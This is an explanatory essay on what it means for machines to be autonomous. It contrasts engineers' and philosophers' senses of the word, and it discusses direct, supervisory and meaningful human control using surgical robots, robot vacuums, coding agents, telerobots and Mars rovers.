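# Engineering autonomy and full autonomy: what it means for a machine to act outside its operators' direct control

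## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it does its job without a person steering it along the way. Philosophers use a stricter definition, under which an autonomous agent governs itself, and on many accounts this includes choosing its own goals. Both definitions appear in writing about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The distinction matters because people can easily go from calling a machine autonomous to concluding that the machine, and not anyone who built or ran it, is to blame for the harm it does.

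### Three machines

A surgeon using a da Vinci system sits at a console, sees the inside of the patient through a three-dimensional camera, and moves instruments on mechanical arms at the bedside. Surgeons have performed more than 20 million procedures this way, according to the system's maker, Intuitive (2026). People call such a device a surgical robot, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a guide for patients and doctors, that it "is not actually a robot", because it can operate only while a person controls it directly. Researchers have come closer to autonomy in the laboratory, where a robot completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, as Nordqvist reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). In hospitals the surgeon still controls the operation, and would remain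 in charge even under "supervised autonomy", Intuitive's longer-term vision.

A robot vacuum plans its own path across the floor and around furniture without an operator. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which determines what a machine needs to do, from control, which does it. By this distinction, the vacuum's autonomy lies in planning where to go next. The paper points out that the vacuuming itself is not autonomous, since an ordinary vacuum cleaner does that too.

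The remaining example is an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can run commands, edit files and test the results. Someone asks it to fix a bug in a large piece of software and leaves it to work for hours.

How long such agents work alone depends on the measure. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in February 2026 that in the longest sessions the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports much larger figures, but it measures a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic warned against mixing the two measures,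 in a passage quoted by the newsletter Latent Space, because METR's hours reflect how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. Neither measure shows who chose the task. These figures have since changed, and by November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

### Self and law

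The word *autonomy* combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and it began as a political term. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state had autonomy if it had the authority to enact its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. People did not widely think of autonomy as a property of persons until the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Immanuel Kant described it as giving oneself the law, which is close to the Greek meaning.

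*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects autonomy with law and the similar-sounding word "automaton" with movement. By etymology alone, a robot vacuum would count as an automaton but not as autonomous, because it moves by itself but makes no laws.

### Engineering autonomy, full autonomy and radical autonomy

Engineering autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without being under anyone's direct control. Direct control means steering a machine's behaviour as it happens, by receiving information about what the machine is doing and sending corrections in time to affect it. An operator can do this without being in the same room as the machine. In July 2026, two humanoid robots from a laboratory at the University of California San Diego made news for performing surgery with no doctor present, but surgeons were controlling them remotely, as Curl reported in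 *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026).

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses "full autonomy" to mean the capacity to decide for oneself what one's final goals or principles will be. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he calls the engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak" because it assumes that the machine already has a set purpose and leaves open only whether it can carry out its general instructions in particular situations. His example of full autonomy is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realizing justice.

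Radical autonomy is independence from every outside influence, including origin, upbringing and design. It goes well beyond full autonomy. A woman who gives up a political career at forty to raise her children has changed what she lives for, perhaps entirely on her own judgment, but her parents, schooling and brain chemistry all helped shape that judgment. The Greeks did not require such independence either, since a city could owe its customs to its neighbours and still pass its own laws.

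A self-driving car with a fixed purpose has engineering autonomy because it chooses its lane, its speed and when to brake without a driver. It lacks full autonomy because it has no say in its purpose, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Totschnig remarks that its programmers could equally have set it to knock over all the stop signs in an area or to burn its fuel as fast as possible. The car also lacks radical autonomy, since people designed every part of it.

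Of the three machines above, the da Vinci lacks even engineering autonomy, because a surgeon controls its movements by hand. The vacuum has engineering autonomy, and so does the coding agent for as long as it works without correction. The agent may set itself dozens of smaller goals along the way, such as finding out which test fails, but the job itself came from the person who typed the request.

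Other authors make similar distinctions under different names. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts weak autonomy, in which an agent chooses the means to goals that others have given it, with strong autonomy, which includes defining one's own goals and values. According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish engineering autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how one acts. This is not quite full autonomy, because someone might choose each act freely while serving an aim they never thought to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) emphasizes living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Theories of self-government differ a good deal over what makes a goal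 one's own, and "full autonomy" refers to one strong version of self-government.

### Where Sullins draws the line

John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, needs only the engineering sense of autonomy for his argument in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He argues that a robot is a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour seems intentional, and it occupies a position of responsibility. He admits that philosophers find autonomy hard to define and stays out of the dispute. He means only that a robot is "not under the direct control of any other agent or user". That excludes telerobots, which a person directs from a distance, and any robot that is temporarily behaving like one. The phrase "any other agent" is broad enough to include other machines, so a robot that obeys a controlling computer at every step would fail the test, as a telerobot like the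 da Vinci does.

Sullins does not claim that any robot has radical autonomy, and he seriously doubts that human beings have it. In a later version of the paper, which cites works from 2009, he keeps the definition almost word for word and adds references to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and to Patrick Lin and colleagues, whose usage he follows.

Selmer Bringsjord objected that robots can never have an autonomous will because they can never do anything their programming does not make them do. Sullins answers that human beliefs, goals and desires are also products of culture, environment, education and brain chemistry, so if outside shaping rules out an autonomous will in robots, it rules one out in humans too. This is a good reply to anyone who makes radical autonomy a condition of moral agency. It does not apply to full autonomy, because people can often reconsider what they live for even though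 their upbringing shaped them, while a robot vacuum cannot.

The engineering sense of autonomy sets a low bar. Sullins grants that bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses all meet it, and he denies that this alone makes any of them a responsible moral agent. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* sets a higher bar even for the technical use. It calls a system automated if it merely runs without human intervention, and autonomous only if it can put together different courses of action and select among them. Sullins comes close to this when he says that autonomous robots in particular must make at least some of the major decisions about their actions using their own programming. A coffee machine that brews at seven every morning runs outside anyone's direct control but makes no such decisions. The vacuum does make such decisions, though Sullins finds them "not terribly interesting philosophically".

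### Operators, programmers and users

"Not under anyone's control" is ambiguous unless we know who could have been in control. The operator directs or supervises a machine while it runs, the programmer shaped its behavior beforehand, and the user is the person it works for. One person can have more than one of these roles. The surgeon at the console is both the da Vinci's operator and its user, while its programmers are engineers who may never enter an operating room. The householder is the robot vacuum's user, but the vacuum has no operator while it navigates by itself. Roles can also change during a job. The person who gives the coding agent a task starts as a user and becomes an operator when they interrupt to correct it.

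Sullins similarly describes the relations as running from programmer to robot to user for robots in general, and from operator to robot to victim for telerobots in morally serious cases, such as armed drones.

Engineering autonomy is independence from an operator. A machine that is autonomous in this sense is still influenced by its programmer. A robot vacuum, for example, picks its path by running a program that someone wrote for it, but the programmer does not steer it during the run.

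Tollon doubts even this limited definition. He borrows an argument from Richard Alterman, who divides a system's life into a preparation stage and a running stage. When a running system hits an error, its developers withdraw it, repair it and release it again. This cycle repeats many times, so the system's intelligence comes from both stages, and Tollon concludes that the term "autonomy" does not describe how people design such systems. The argument shows that developers deserve much of the credit for a machine's intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to the definition, which concerns a particular period of activity. A robot vacuum repaired in March can still clean a floor in April with no one directing it. Tollon himself allows that "autonomous" may apply to descriptions of a machine even if it misdescribes the design process.

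### Agents, goals and free choice

An agent is a being with the capacity to act. Many philosophers add that an agent acts only when it does something intentionally, which *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* presents as the standard conception. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* explains that computer scientists use a weaker definition, under which a system has agency if it can act differently on different inputs to reach a goal. A system can have a lot of agency in this sense but little autonomy, as when a coding agent has powerful tools but asks for approval before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates the two notions for that reason. Sullins links them, holding that the better an autonomous machine achieves its goals, the more agency observers can ascribe to it.

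A moral agent is one whose actions can be right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can be responsible for them. The usual view is that responsibility requires autonomy in the philosophers' sense. But autonomy does not imply responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, so a machine can have some technical autonomy without raising any question of its own responsibility.

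A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. It is easy to mistake a machine that sets subordinate goals for one that sets final goals. Totschnig's example is a model by Mark Witkowski and Kostas Stathis, who require an autonomous agent to set and maintain its own agenda of goals. Their agent picks its goals using an order of preferences that it did not choose, so it is not fully autonomous, even though setting its own agenda sounds like full autonomy.

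Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, one in which earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) are incompatibilists who hold that the world is not deterministic and that humans choose freely. This dispute bears on machines because Johnson reserves moral autonomy for humans, arguing that designers and users determine what a machine does. Tollon objects that this argument presupposes libertarianism, which is controversial. A compatibilist cannot deny a machine moral autonomy merely because its program determines its behaviour, and would have to identify something else the machine lacks.

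### The phrase "fully autonomous"

In engineering, "fully autonomous" usually means that no person takes part while the machine operates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase this way for "level 5" cars, the top grade on the car industry's automation scale. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) calls AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, fully autonomous because it operates independently. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but it cannot decide whether to pursue winning.

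Totschnig's readers use "full autonomy" for an agent that can change its own goals, as does *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer science reply to him. A slogan that uses the term can therefore mean different things to different readers. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. Its title could be read more broadly, as a warning against any machine that runs with nobody in charge. An unsupervised self-driving car with a fixed purpose falls outside the paper's definition, though an engineer might well call it fully autonomous.

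## What counts as direct control

A machine has engineering autonomy when it does its task outside anyone's direct control, so the definition is only as clear as the meaning of "direct control". A surgeon at a da Vinci console clearly has direct control, while a robot vacuum's owner who has gone to work does not. It is less clear whether a safety driver who has not touched the wheel of a self-driving car for an hour has direct control, or whether a guard with only a stop button does.

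### Causing and controlling

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) distinguishes control from causation. A marksman who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight but cannot control the bullet once it has left the barrel, even after seeing someone step into the line of fire.

The marksman had some control over where the bullet would go, because aiming is a skill. *The contours of control*, a paper on the philosophy of action, compares a professional darts player with an amateur when both are trying to hit the triple twenty. The professional has more control, partly because he has a larger and subtler stock of plans for the throw, which might cover his stance, his grip and where he directs his attention. But once they let go of the dart, neither player can correct its path. Direct control is control over the object while it is on its way, and people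 can lack it even when they have a lot of control over the result.

Unlike a marksman, the operator of a wire-guided missile can still steer it after firing. The operator keeps a sight on the target while corrections travel to the missile along a wire. This requires both information about the missile's course and a working link for changing it. If the wire snaps, the operator can watch the missile but not steer it, and with a fogged sight the operator can only guess which commands to send.

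Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* says that one system controls another if it receives statements from that system and sends it commands. A driver, for example, watches and listens to the car and the road, and turns the wheel in response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Any of these can fail, including by happening too late. A two-second delay hardly matters to someone steering a barge, but it would make a racing drone impossible to fly.

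Dennett uses a drone to show what a controller needs. Engineers call each independent way a machine can move a degree of freedom, and the pilot on the ground needs a knob or button to control each one. If the drone has a swivelling camera but the pilot has no knob for it, wind and vibration determine where it points. "A degree of freedom is an opportunity for control," Dennett told Tufts Now (2020). One knob for each degree of freedom is a simplification, because an ordinary four-rotor drone can move and turn in six ways but takes only four inputs from its pilot. It cannot slide sideways without tilting, so the pilot cannot choose the slide and the tilt separately.

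In his earlier book *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. He limited the definition to normal states because no one controls anything in every respect. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher pointed out in 1969 that even a driver in full control of a car cannot make it go sideways or upwards. Dennett's definition also allows for degrees of control, so a pilot who can change the drone's height but not its heading partly controls it. The definition also implies that a controller must have wants, or at least states that work like wants. Gravity pulls the bullet down but does not control it, because gravity has no such states.

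### Moving the pilot's work on board

Dennett then imagines moving the pilot's controls into the drone. Onboard sensors supply the information that used to appear on the pilot's screen, and circuits do what the pilot's hands did. The drone is now under no agent's control but its own. It still obeys the same physics, and people still designed all of it, but information and corrections now travel around a loop inside the drone instead of passing through a person on the ground.

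In a drone's ground station, a pilot watches a screen and pushes buttons to move the aircraft. Dennett spent much of his career attacking the idea that human beings work this way, with an inner witness who watches a screen in the head and pushes buttons to move the body. He called this picture the Cartesian Theatre. Moving the pilot's job on board the drone means splitting it into parts that are not pilots. *growing autonomy 2* (2019), a blog report on a workshop talk that Dennett gave with the philosopher Keith Frankish, lists some of those parts. They include detectors that recognise features of the surroundings, and controllers that combine many inputs and vary their outputs accordingly. The outputs then compete to drive the motors.

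A homing missile uses its own seeker to follow the target. Like the bullet, it flies with no operator, so Sullins's phrase "not under the direct control of any other agent" is true of both. The phrase rules out control by another agent but doesn't specify what, if anything, is in control. The missile is autonomous in the engineers' sense because an onboard system compares the target's position with the missile's heading and corrects the difference. The bullet has no such system, so it is out of control but not autonomous in this sense.

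A machine can control itself without controlling everything that affects it. Michael Wheeler summarises Dennett's discussion of self-control in his chapter *Autonomy* for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He gives the example of a footballer who controls a free kick by allowing for the wind, or even using it, without controlling the wind itself. Wheeler adds that someone can sometimes steer a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings, without undermining its claim to autonomy. A householder who shuts the bedroom door before going to work influences where the robot vacuum will go, but the vacuum still steers itself. If the householder instead follows the vacuum around and blocks it with a foot whenever it heads the wrong way, that is direct control, because the householder is watching the vacuum and correcting its course as it moves, through the foot and the bump sensor.

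### When no one is steering

A machine may run without anyone steering it because no one can intervene, because someone can but does not, because someone has delegated the choice, or because someone tried to intervene and failed. The machine is outside direct control for as long as any of these situations lasts, though the case where someone can intervene but does not needs some care.

A machine is most clearly outside direct control when no one can intervene. Examples are a homing missile without a radio and a spacecraft behind the Moon, where signals from Earth cannot reach it. Whether such a machine is also autonomous depends on whether it controls itself.

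The safety driver is harder to classify. *Elbow Room* defines control by what a controller *can* do, so by its definition the safety driver controls the car for the whole trip, since they could brake or turn at any moment. Direct control requires actually steering, but steering can look like doing nothing. An ordinary motorist on a straight road also sits almost still, yet is clearly driving.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if both drivers fell asleep. The ordinary car would soon drift out of its lane, while the self-driving car would carry on, at least until it met something it could not handle. So on that stretch of road the self-driving car was steering itself, and the safety driver had the power to intervene but was not using it. A safety driver who looks down at a phone has less of that power, because they still have a link to the car but no information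 about what it is doing.

*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* holds that agents lack a certain kind of control over their own goals if someone else could arbitrarily decide those goals for them. This is true even if the other person never does so, because the agents then have their goals only by permission. The idea resembles the republican view in political philosophy that a slave with a lenient master is still not free. The paper expressly applies it to goals and not to actions, so it bears on full autonomy more than on engineering autonomy. An owner who could rewrite a machine's goals at any time may threaten its full autonomy, but having that power is not the same as directly controlling what the machine does.

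Someone who delegates a task gives up control of some choices and keeps control of others. Chin and colleagues similarly write that someone can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A delivery firm, for example, decides which parcels go to which addresses and leaves the driving to the driver. Likewise, someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug chooses the job but doesn't directly control which file the agent opens first.

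Operators who delegate a task are no longer steering, but some can still step in, as a firm can if it is able to phone its driver. In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets the goals and steps in occasionally while a computer does the moment-to-moment steering.

People can also give up control of a choice without anything else taking control of it. Wheeler mentions tennis players who flip a coin or a racquet to settle who serves first. They deliberately put the choice outside their own control, but the coin or racquet does not control it either. When a person delegates a route to a self-driving car, however, the car uses what it senses of the road to choose.

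In the remaining case, an operator tells a drone to turn and it flies straight on. The operator has lost direct control, at least of the drone's heading, but this alone does not make the drone autonomous. If someone has jammed the radio and the drone's software is bringing it home, it is flying itself. If a rotor has broken and the drone is falling, neither the operator nor the drone is in control. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that disruption caused by AI can be enough for people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

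### Is a stop button enough?

Rescher distinguished the power to bring about a result from the power to prevent one. He described a pipe with two valves and a different person at each. Either person alone can stop the water, but neither can make it flow unless the other's valve is open too.

A guard with only a stop button can prevent a robot from entering a room by stopping it in the corridor, but cannot send it to the room next door. The robot's normal states include many speeds and directions, and the guard can choose only standing still. So the guard has very little control over the robot by the definition in *Elbow Room*.

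Chin and colleagues use a term from cybernetics, requisite variety, to explain the problem. A controller needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances that the surroundings produce, including the ability to apply enough force and act often enough. A guard who can only stop the machine can deal only with problems that stopping solves. That may be enough for a slow warehouse robot, but a drone falls if its motors stop, and a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane may cause a crash. A stop button is also of little use to a guard who cannot see what the machine is doing or finds out too late.

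A stop button alone gives control over whether a machine runs, but not direct control over how it does its task. Almost every machine has an off switch, and people still call a robot vacuum autonomous when its owner is home and could turn it off.

### Unpredictability

A machine can be autonomous and entirely predictable, though people sometimes treat surprising behaviour as a sign that a machine is acting by itself. If a robot vacuum runs a fixed program in a room where nothing changes, an engineer with the code and an accurate enough floor plan could work out its whole path in advance. The vacuum would still steer itself along that path. Predicting something doesn't require the ability to change it, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses.

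Self-control can make a result easier to predict. A gust of wind pushes a bullet off course, but a homing missile corrects for the gust, so where the missile will end up is easier to predict. Dennett holds that autonomy does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. He said in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, that free will has nothing to do with determinism or indeterminism, and that "it has to do with control".

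Unpredictability is not enough for autonomy either. An untied party balloon flies unpredictably when released, but it does not control its flight. A machine can also be unpredictable while a person has complete control of it. If a drone pilot rolls a die every ten seconds to decide which way to fly, not even the pilot knows where the drone will go next, but the pilot is steering it the whole time.

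Dennett believes people value unpredictability so much because many of them have inflated a sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will does not require. The wish for privacy is sensible because someone who knows exactly how you think may be able to use that knowledge to control you. Wheeler notes that it can be rational to leave a choice to chance when a competitor is trying to predict it, as a footballer might when taking penalties. Unpredictability helps the player stay in control in that situation, but it is a tactic against an opponent, and a vacuum cleaner has no opponents, so it loses nothing if its owner knows where it will go next.

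### Human control without an operator

A machine that no one is steering may still be under human control in a broader sense. Chin and colleagues report that the philosopher Sven Nyholm distinguishes direct from indirect control, and robust from non-robust control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a detailed account of this broader kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but had no detailed theory of it.

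They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, people have "guidance control" over an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions that a machine must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the machine responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
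- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the machine does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it, who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires an operator. For example, a driverless shuttle might slow down near a school because its designers and the city care about children's safety, and speed up again when the street is clear. The engineers who approved it understand how it behaves and answer for it. The shuttle therefore meets both necessary conditions for meaningful human control, even though no one is steering it.

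A rifle bullet meets one condition for human control, because the shot can easily be traced to a marksman who knows what bullets do. It fails the other because it does not respond to the marksman's reasons and will not turn aside for a child. A machine that can recognise the child and swerve is therefore under more human control in this sense, even though no operator is steering either one.

Having an operator does not guarantee meaningful control. Suppose a soldier must approve each target that a computer recommends, but has only a few seconds to decide and no idea how the computer chose it. The soldier could refuse, but if they approve everything, the weapon may not respond to their reasons at all. They also do not understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

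The account leaves open how to decide which reasons are relevant when people's reasons conflict, as they often do. The shuttle's passengers may want it to go faster, while people who live on the street want it to go slower. Tracing is also difficult for machines that learn from data, because engineers may know what such a machine tends to do without knowing why it did something in particular. The account requires understanding the machine's abilities and likely effects, which is easier than explaining every decision, but people can disagree about how much understanding is enough.

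Even so, the shuttle has engineering autonomy, because it drives itself. Its case shows that a machine can be outside everyone's direct control and still be under some human control.

### Preparation and running

Tollon takes up Alterman's objection that the developers who keep taking a machine back for repairs are partly responsible for its independence while it runs. In *Rethinking Autonomy* (2000), Alterman calls this kind of development a "joint person–machine practice".

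Dennett's drone is open to the same objection. In the talk with Frankish, the drone gains its skills gradually, as its developers send it out, review its performance and tune the process that selects its actions. By the time it flies well, much of its success is due to the developers.

Even so, a claim about what happens while a machine runs can be true whatever happened before. Before a student pilot's first solo flight, an instructor has trained the student for months. The instructor will review the flight afterwards, may order more lessons, and deserves much of the credit if the landing is good. But the student still flies alone, because no one else is at the controls, and the drone flies alone in the same sense.

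Tollon's own example supports this reply. He imagines a person programming a military drone's target location before take-off, and writes that "from the moment of take-off, the drone acts autonomously in executing the strike". The strike kills civilians, and Tollon blames human error rather than the drone. The example is consistent with his view, since he allows the word "autonomous" in descriptions of machines, but engineering autonomy has always described how a machine operates.

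Deborah Johnson worries that people will confuse the engineering sense of autonomy with the moral one. Tollon replies that this worry is unnecessary because the engineering sense does not refer to anything. But if it refers to how a machine operates during a run, people can still confuse the two senses, and Johnson's worry stands.

Alterman's argument is stronger when developers change a machine while it is working. Suppose a company monitors its delivery robots and sends them new software. An update that arrives overnight is part of the preparation for the next day. But if an engineer sees a robot heading for a staircase and sends a change that turns it around, the engineer has steered the robot, even if the company calls the change an update. A fix that arrives halfway through a long delivery and affects only the rest of the route is less clear. It is direct control if the engineer was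 following that delivery and correcting it, but not if the engineer was improving the software for every robot running it.

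## Telerobots and autonomous machines

Roboticists call a machine that people operate from a distance a telerobot, from the Greek *tele*, meaning far. An engineer who turns a delivery robot away from a staircase is briefly operating it this way. Sullins's definition of autonomy excludes telerobots, so anyone applying the definition needs to know which machines count as telerobots. Engineers disagree on this, and some reserve the word for machines that can do part of a job by themselves, while Sullins uses it for those that can do almost nothing without an operator.

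### Three definitions of a telerobot

Sullins describes a telerobot as a remote-controlled machine that makes only minimal decisions on its own. It does not need complex AI because its operator supplies the intelligence, and people take part in every major decision. His examples include deep-sea exploration robots, the Predator drone and NASA's Mars rovers.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the word differently. In 1992 he distinguished a teleoperator, whose every movement a person controls continuously, from a telerobot, which has partial autonomy. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes the person in charge of a telerobot as a supervisor. The supervisor gives a computer goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and the telerobot carries out the task using these instructions and its own sensors and intelligence. One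 person can supervise many telerobots because they don't need constant steering.

The US National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) has the broadest definition. It mentions Sheridan's distinction but defines a telerobot as any robot that a human operator controls at a distance, however autonomous it is. It also calls the line between robots and telerobots fuzzy, because the hardware is often the same. Connecting any robot arm to a suitable hand controller makes it a telerobot, and researchers have often done this with the PUMA 560, a common laboratory arm.

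A telerobot can be in the same room as its operator. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), extends *tele* to cover any barrier between a person and the place where the robot works, such as radiation or a difference in scale. A surgeon using a da Vinci robot sits a short walk from the patient, but can work through incisions too small for a hand.

The same machine can therefore belong to different categories under different definitions. The da Vinci is a telerobot for Sullins and the National Research Council, but for Sheridan it is a teleoperator and not a telerobot, because the surgeon controls its movements continuously. A rover that finds its own way between points chosen on Earth is a telerobot for Sheridan and the National Research Council, but for Sullins only if finding the way is a minimal decision. A reader who applied Sheridan's definition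 to Sullins would think he was excluding partly autonomous machines, when he mainly means to exclude machines like the da Vinci.

### Supervisory, shared and traded control

Niemeyer and colleagues arrange remote control along a spectrum from direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, to supervisory control, in which the user gives high-level commands and the robot works out the details. Various kinds of shared control lie in between, and many real systems combine all of these.

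Supervisory control takes its name from a manager's relationship with staff. The National Research Council divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, someone supervising an underwater robot that inspects a pipeline first plans the job by deciding which stretch to inspect and how to balance speed against thoroughness. They then teach the robot by entering commands such as "follow this pipe for 200 metres and photograph every joint".

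The robot's computer now steers. It compares the robot's position with the pipe's, corrects the difference and repeats this many times a minute, while the supervisor monitors its reports. If something goes wrong, the supervisor can adjust a setting while the robot keeps going, reprogram it once it has stopped, take over by hand or abandon the job. The supervisor then uses what they learned to help plan the next trip.

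In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes the control loop itself, using what its sensors detect to correct what the machine does. In a looser sense, a person keeps sending instructions through a computer that does not close the loop. The National Research Council points out that the supervisor may be unable to tell the difference, because they see and act through the computer either way. The difference matters for autonomy because only a machine supervised in the strict sense has the kind of onboard control that Dennett gave his drone.

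In traded control, the person and the computer take turns. If the robot gets caught in a fishing net, the supervisor might free it with a joystick and then let the computer resume the inspection. In shared control, they work at the same time on different parts of the job. The supervisor might steer left and right while the computer keeps the robot at a constant depth.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe a proposal for shared control in surgery on a beating heart. The robot senses the heart's motion and adds it to the surgeon's commands, so the instruments move with the heart and the surgeon can work as if it were still. Because the surgeon directly controls where the instruments cut while the robot controls how they follow the heartbeat, it would be misleading to call the whole machine either steered or autonomous.

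In another kind of shared control, a person moves a tool while software barriers and guides, called "virtual fixtures", keep it within a safe region or near a chosen path. Virtual fixtures work like a ruler, which helps someone draw a straighter line faster than they could freehand.

Supervisory control is most useful for tasks of moderate complexity and for tasks where signals take a long time to arrive. For very simple tasks, the National Research Council expects direct control to be quicker, because instructing a machine takes time. For very complex tasks, the instructions may be so hard to write that supervisory control is practically impossible.

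### Moving and waiting

Remote handling began with work on radioactive material. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built machines that let people handle this material from behind shielded walls. Operators ran the motors of his first machines with rows of on–off switches, and found the work slow and awkward because they could not feel what they were touching. He then linked pairs of arms mechanically, so that when the operator moved one arm, the other copied the movement and passed back the forces it met.

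Operators can control a remote arm well when they feel the forces on it immediately. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between the operator's arm and the remote one. Most operators spontaneously adopted a move-and-wait strategy, in which they made one movement without feedback, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next. Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people did it without one.

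The reason is that each movement costs roughly one delay. If a task takes time *T₀* without any delay and needs *N* separate movements, then with a round-trip delay of *d* it takes about

*T* = *T₀* + *N* × *d*.

In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan put the delay for a machine on the Moon at 2.6 seconds. A one-minute job with 20 movements, each followed by that delay, would take a little under two minutes, which is annoying but bearable. With a 40-minute delay, the same job would take more than 13 hours.

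For Mars, Ferrell and Sheridan gave a minimum delay of 188 seconds and judged even that too long. They seem to have understated the problem, because 188 seconds is about how long light takes to travel one way when Mars is closest to Earth, and a round trip takes at least six minutes.

The speed of light sets a minimum for *d*, but engineers can reduce *N* by letting the machine do more after each command. If it can carry out "pick up the block and put it in the hole" by itself, the operator waits once instead of ten times. This was Ferrell and Sheridan's argument for supervisory control. Their design had three loops. In the loop at the remote site, a computer controlled the machine to reach a short-range goal. A slower loop ran through the operator, who set the goals. In the third, a computer on the operator's side modelled the remote machine so that the operator could predict what it would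 do without waiting for a signal.

In an experiment that Ferrell and Sheridan report, S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and asked people to move a block from one hole to another using as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could use automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. At first this didn't reduce the total number of commands, because people did worse on the parts they still had to do by hand, but eventually it did. They seemed to be using the automation to make the task easier rather than to improve their score. When the routines had bugs, people often called up the display to check that the system was still working.

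Delay depends on the communication link as well as the distance. When Germany's ROTEX experiment flew a robot on the Space Shuttle in 1993, signals took six to seven seconds to make the round trip, even though the Shuttle was much closer than the Moon. Operators on the ground could not usefully feel the forces on the robot, so they worked partly with a simulation that had no delay. A later German robot, ROKVISS, on the International Space Station, had a direct link to the ground with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, short enough for force feedback. Niemeyer and colleagues also describe a 2001 operation in which a surgeon in New York used a fast fibre-optic connection to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg.

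Sheridan adds that supervisory control can help even when the link has no delay. A gripper that senses an object slipping may need to tighten before a person could react, so it makes sense to let the gripper's computer control the grip.

### Why nobody can steer a rover on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover moves more slowly than a person walks, but it is still too fast to steer from Earth. Suppose it is driving at 4 centimetres per second when it photographs a dangerous rock, and a signal takes 20 minutes to travel each way. Even if a driver on Earth responds instantly, the command to turn reaches the rover 40 minutes after it took the picture. By then the rover has travelled 96 metres (2,400 seconds at 4 centimetres per second), so the command arrives too late if the rock was closer than that.

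Both numbers are realistic but somewhat high. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gives the rover's maximum wheel speed as 4.2 centimetres per second. Its average speed is lower. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover Driving Record* reports a drive of 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes in June 2025, or 2.6 centimetres per second on average.

The 40-minute round trip is consistent with Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, which says a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover. But the distance between Earth and Mars varies a lot. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives an average of 225 million kilometres, which makes the round trip about 25 minutes. At the lower speed, the rover would travel 39 metres in that time before a correction arrived. Even when Mars is closest, it would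 travel about 10 metres, far enough to hit a rock.

A driver could still direct every metre of a drive by sending the rover forward one metre at a time and waiting 40 minutes after each move. But this control would not be continuous, and the rover would cover only about a metre and a half per hour.

### How much Perseverance drives itself

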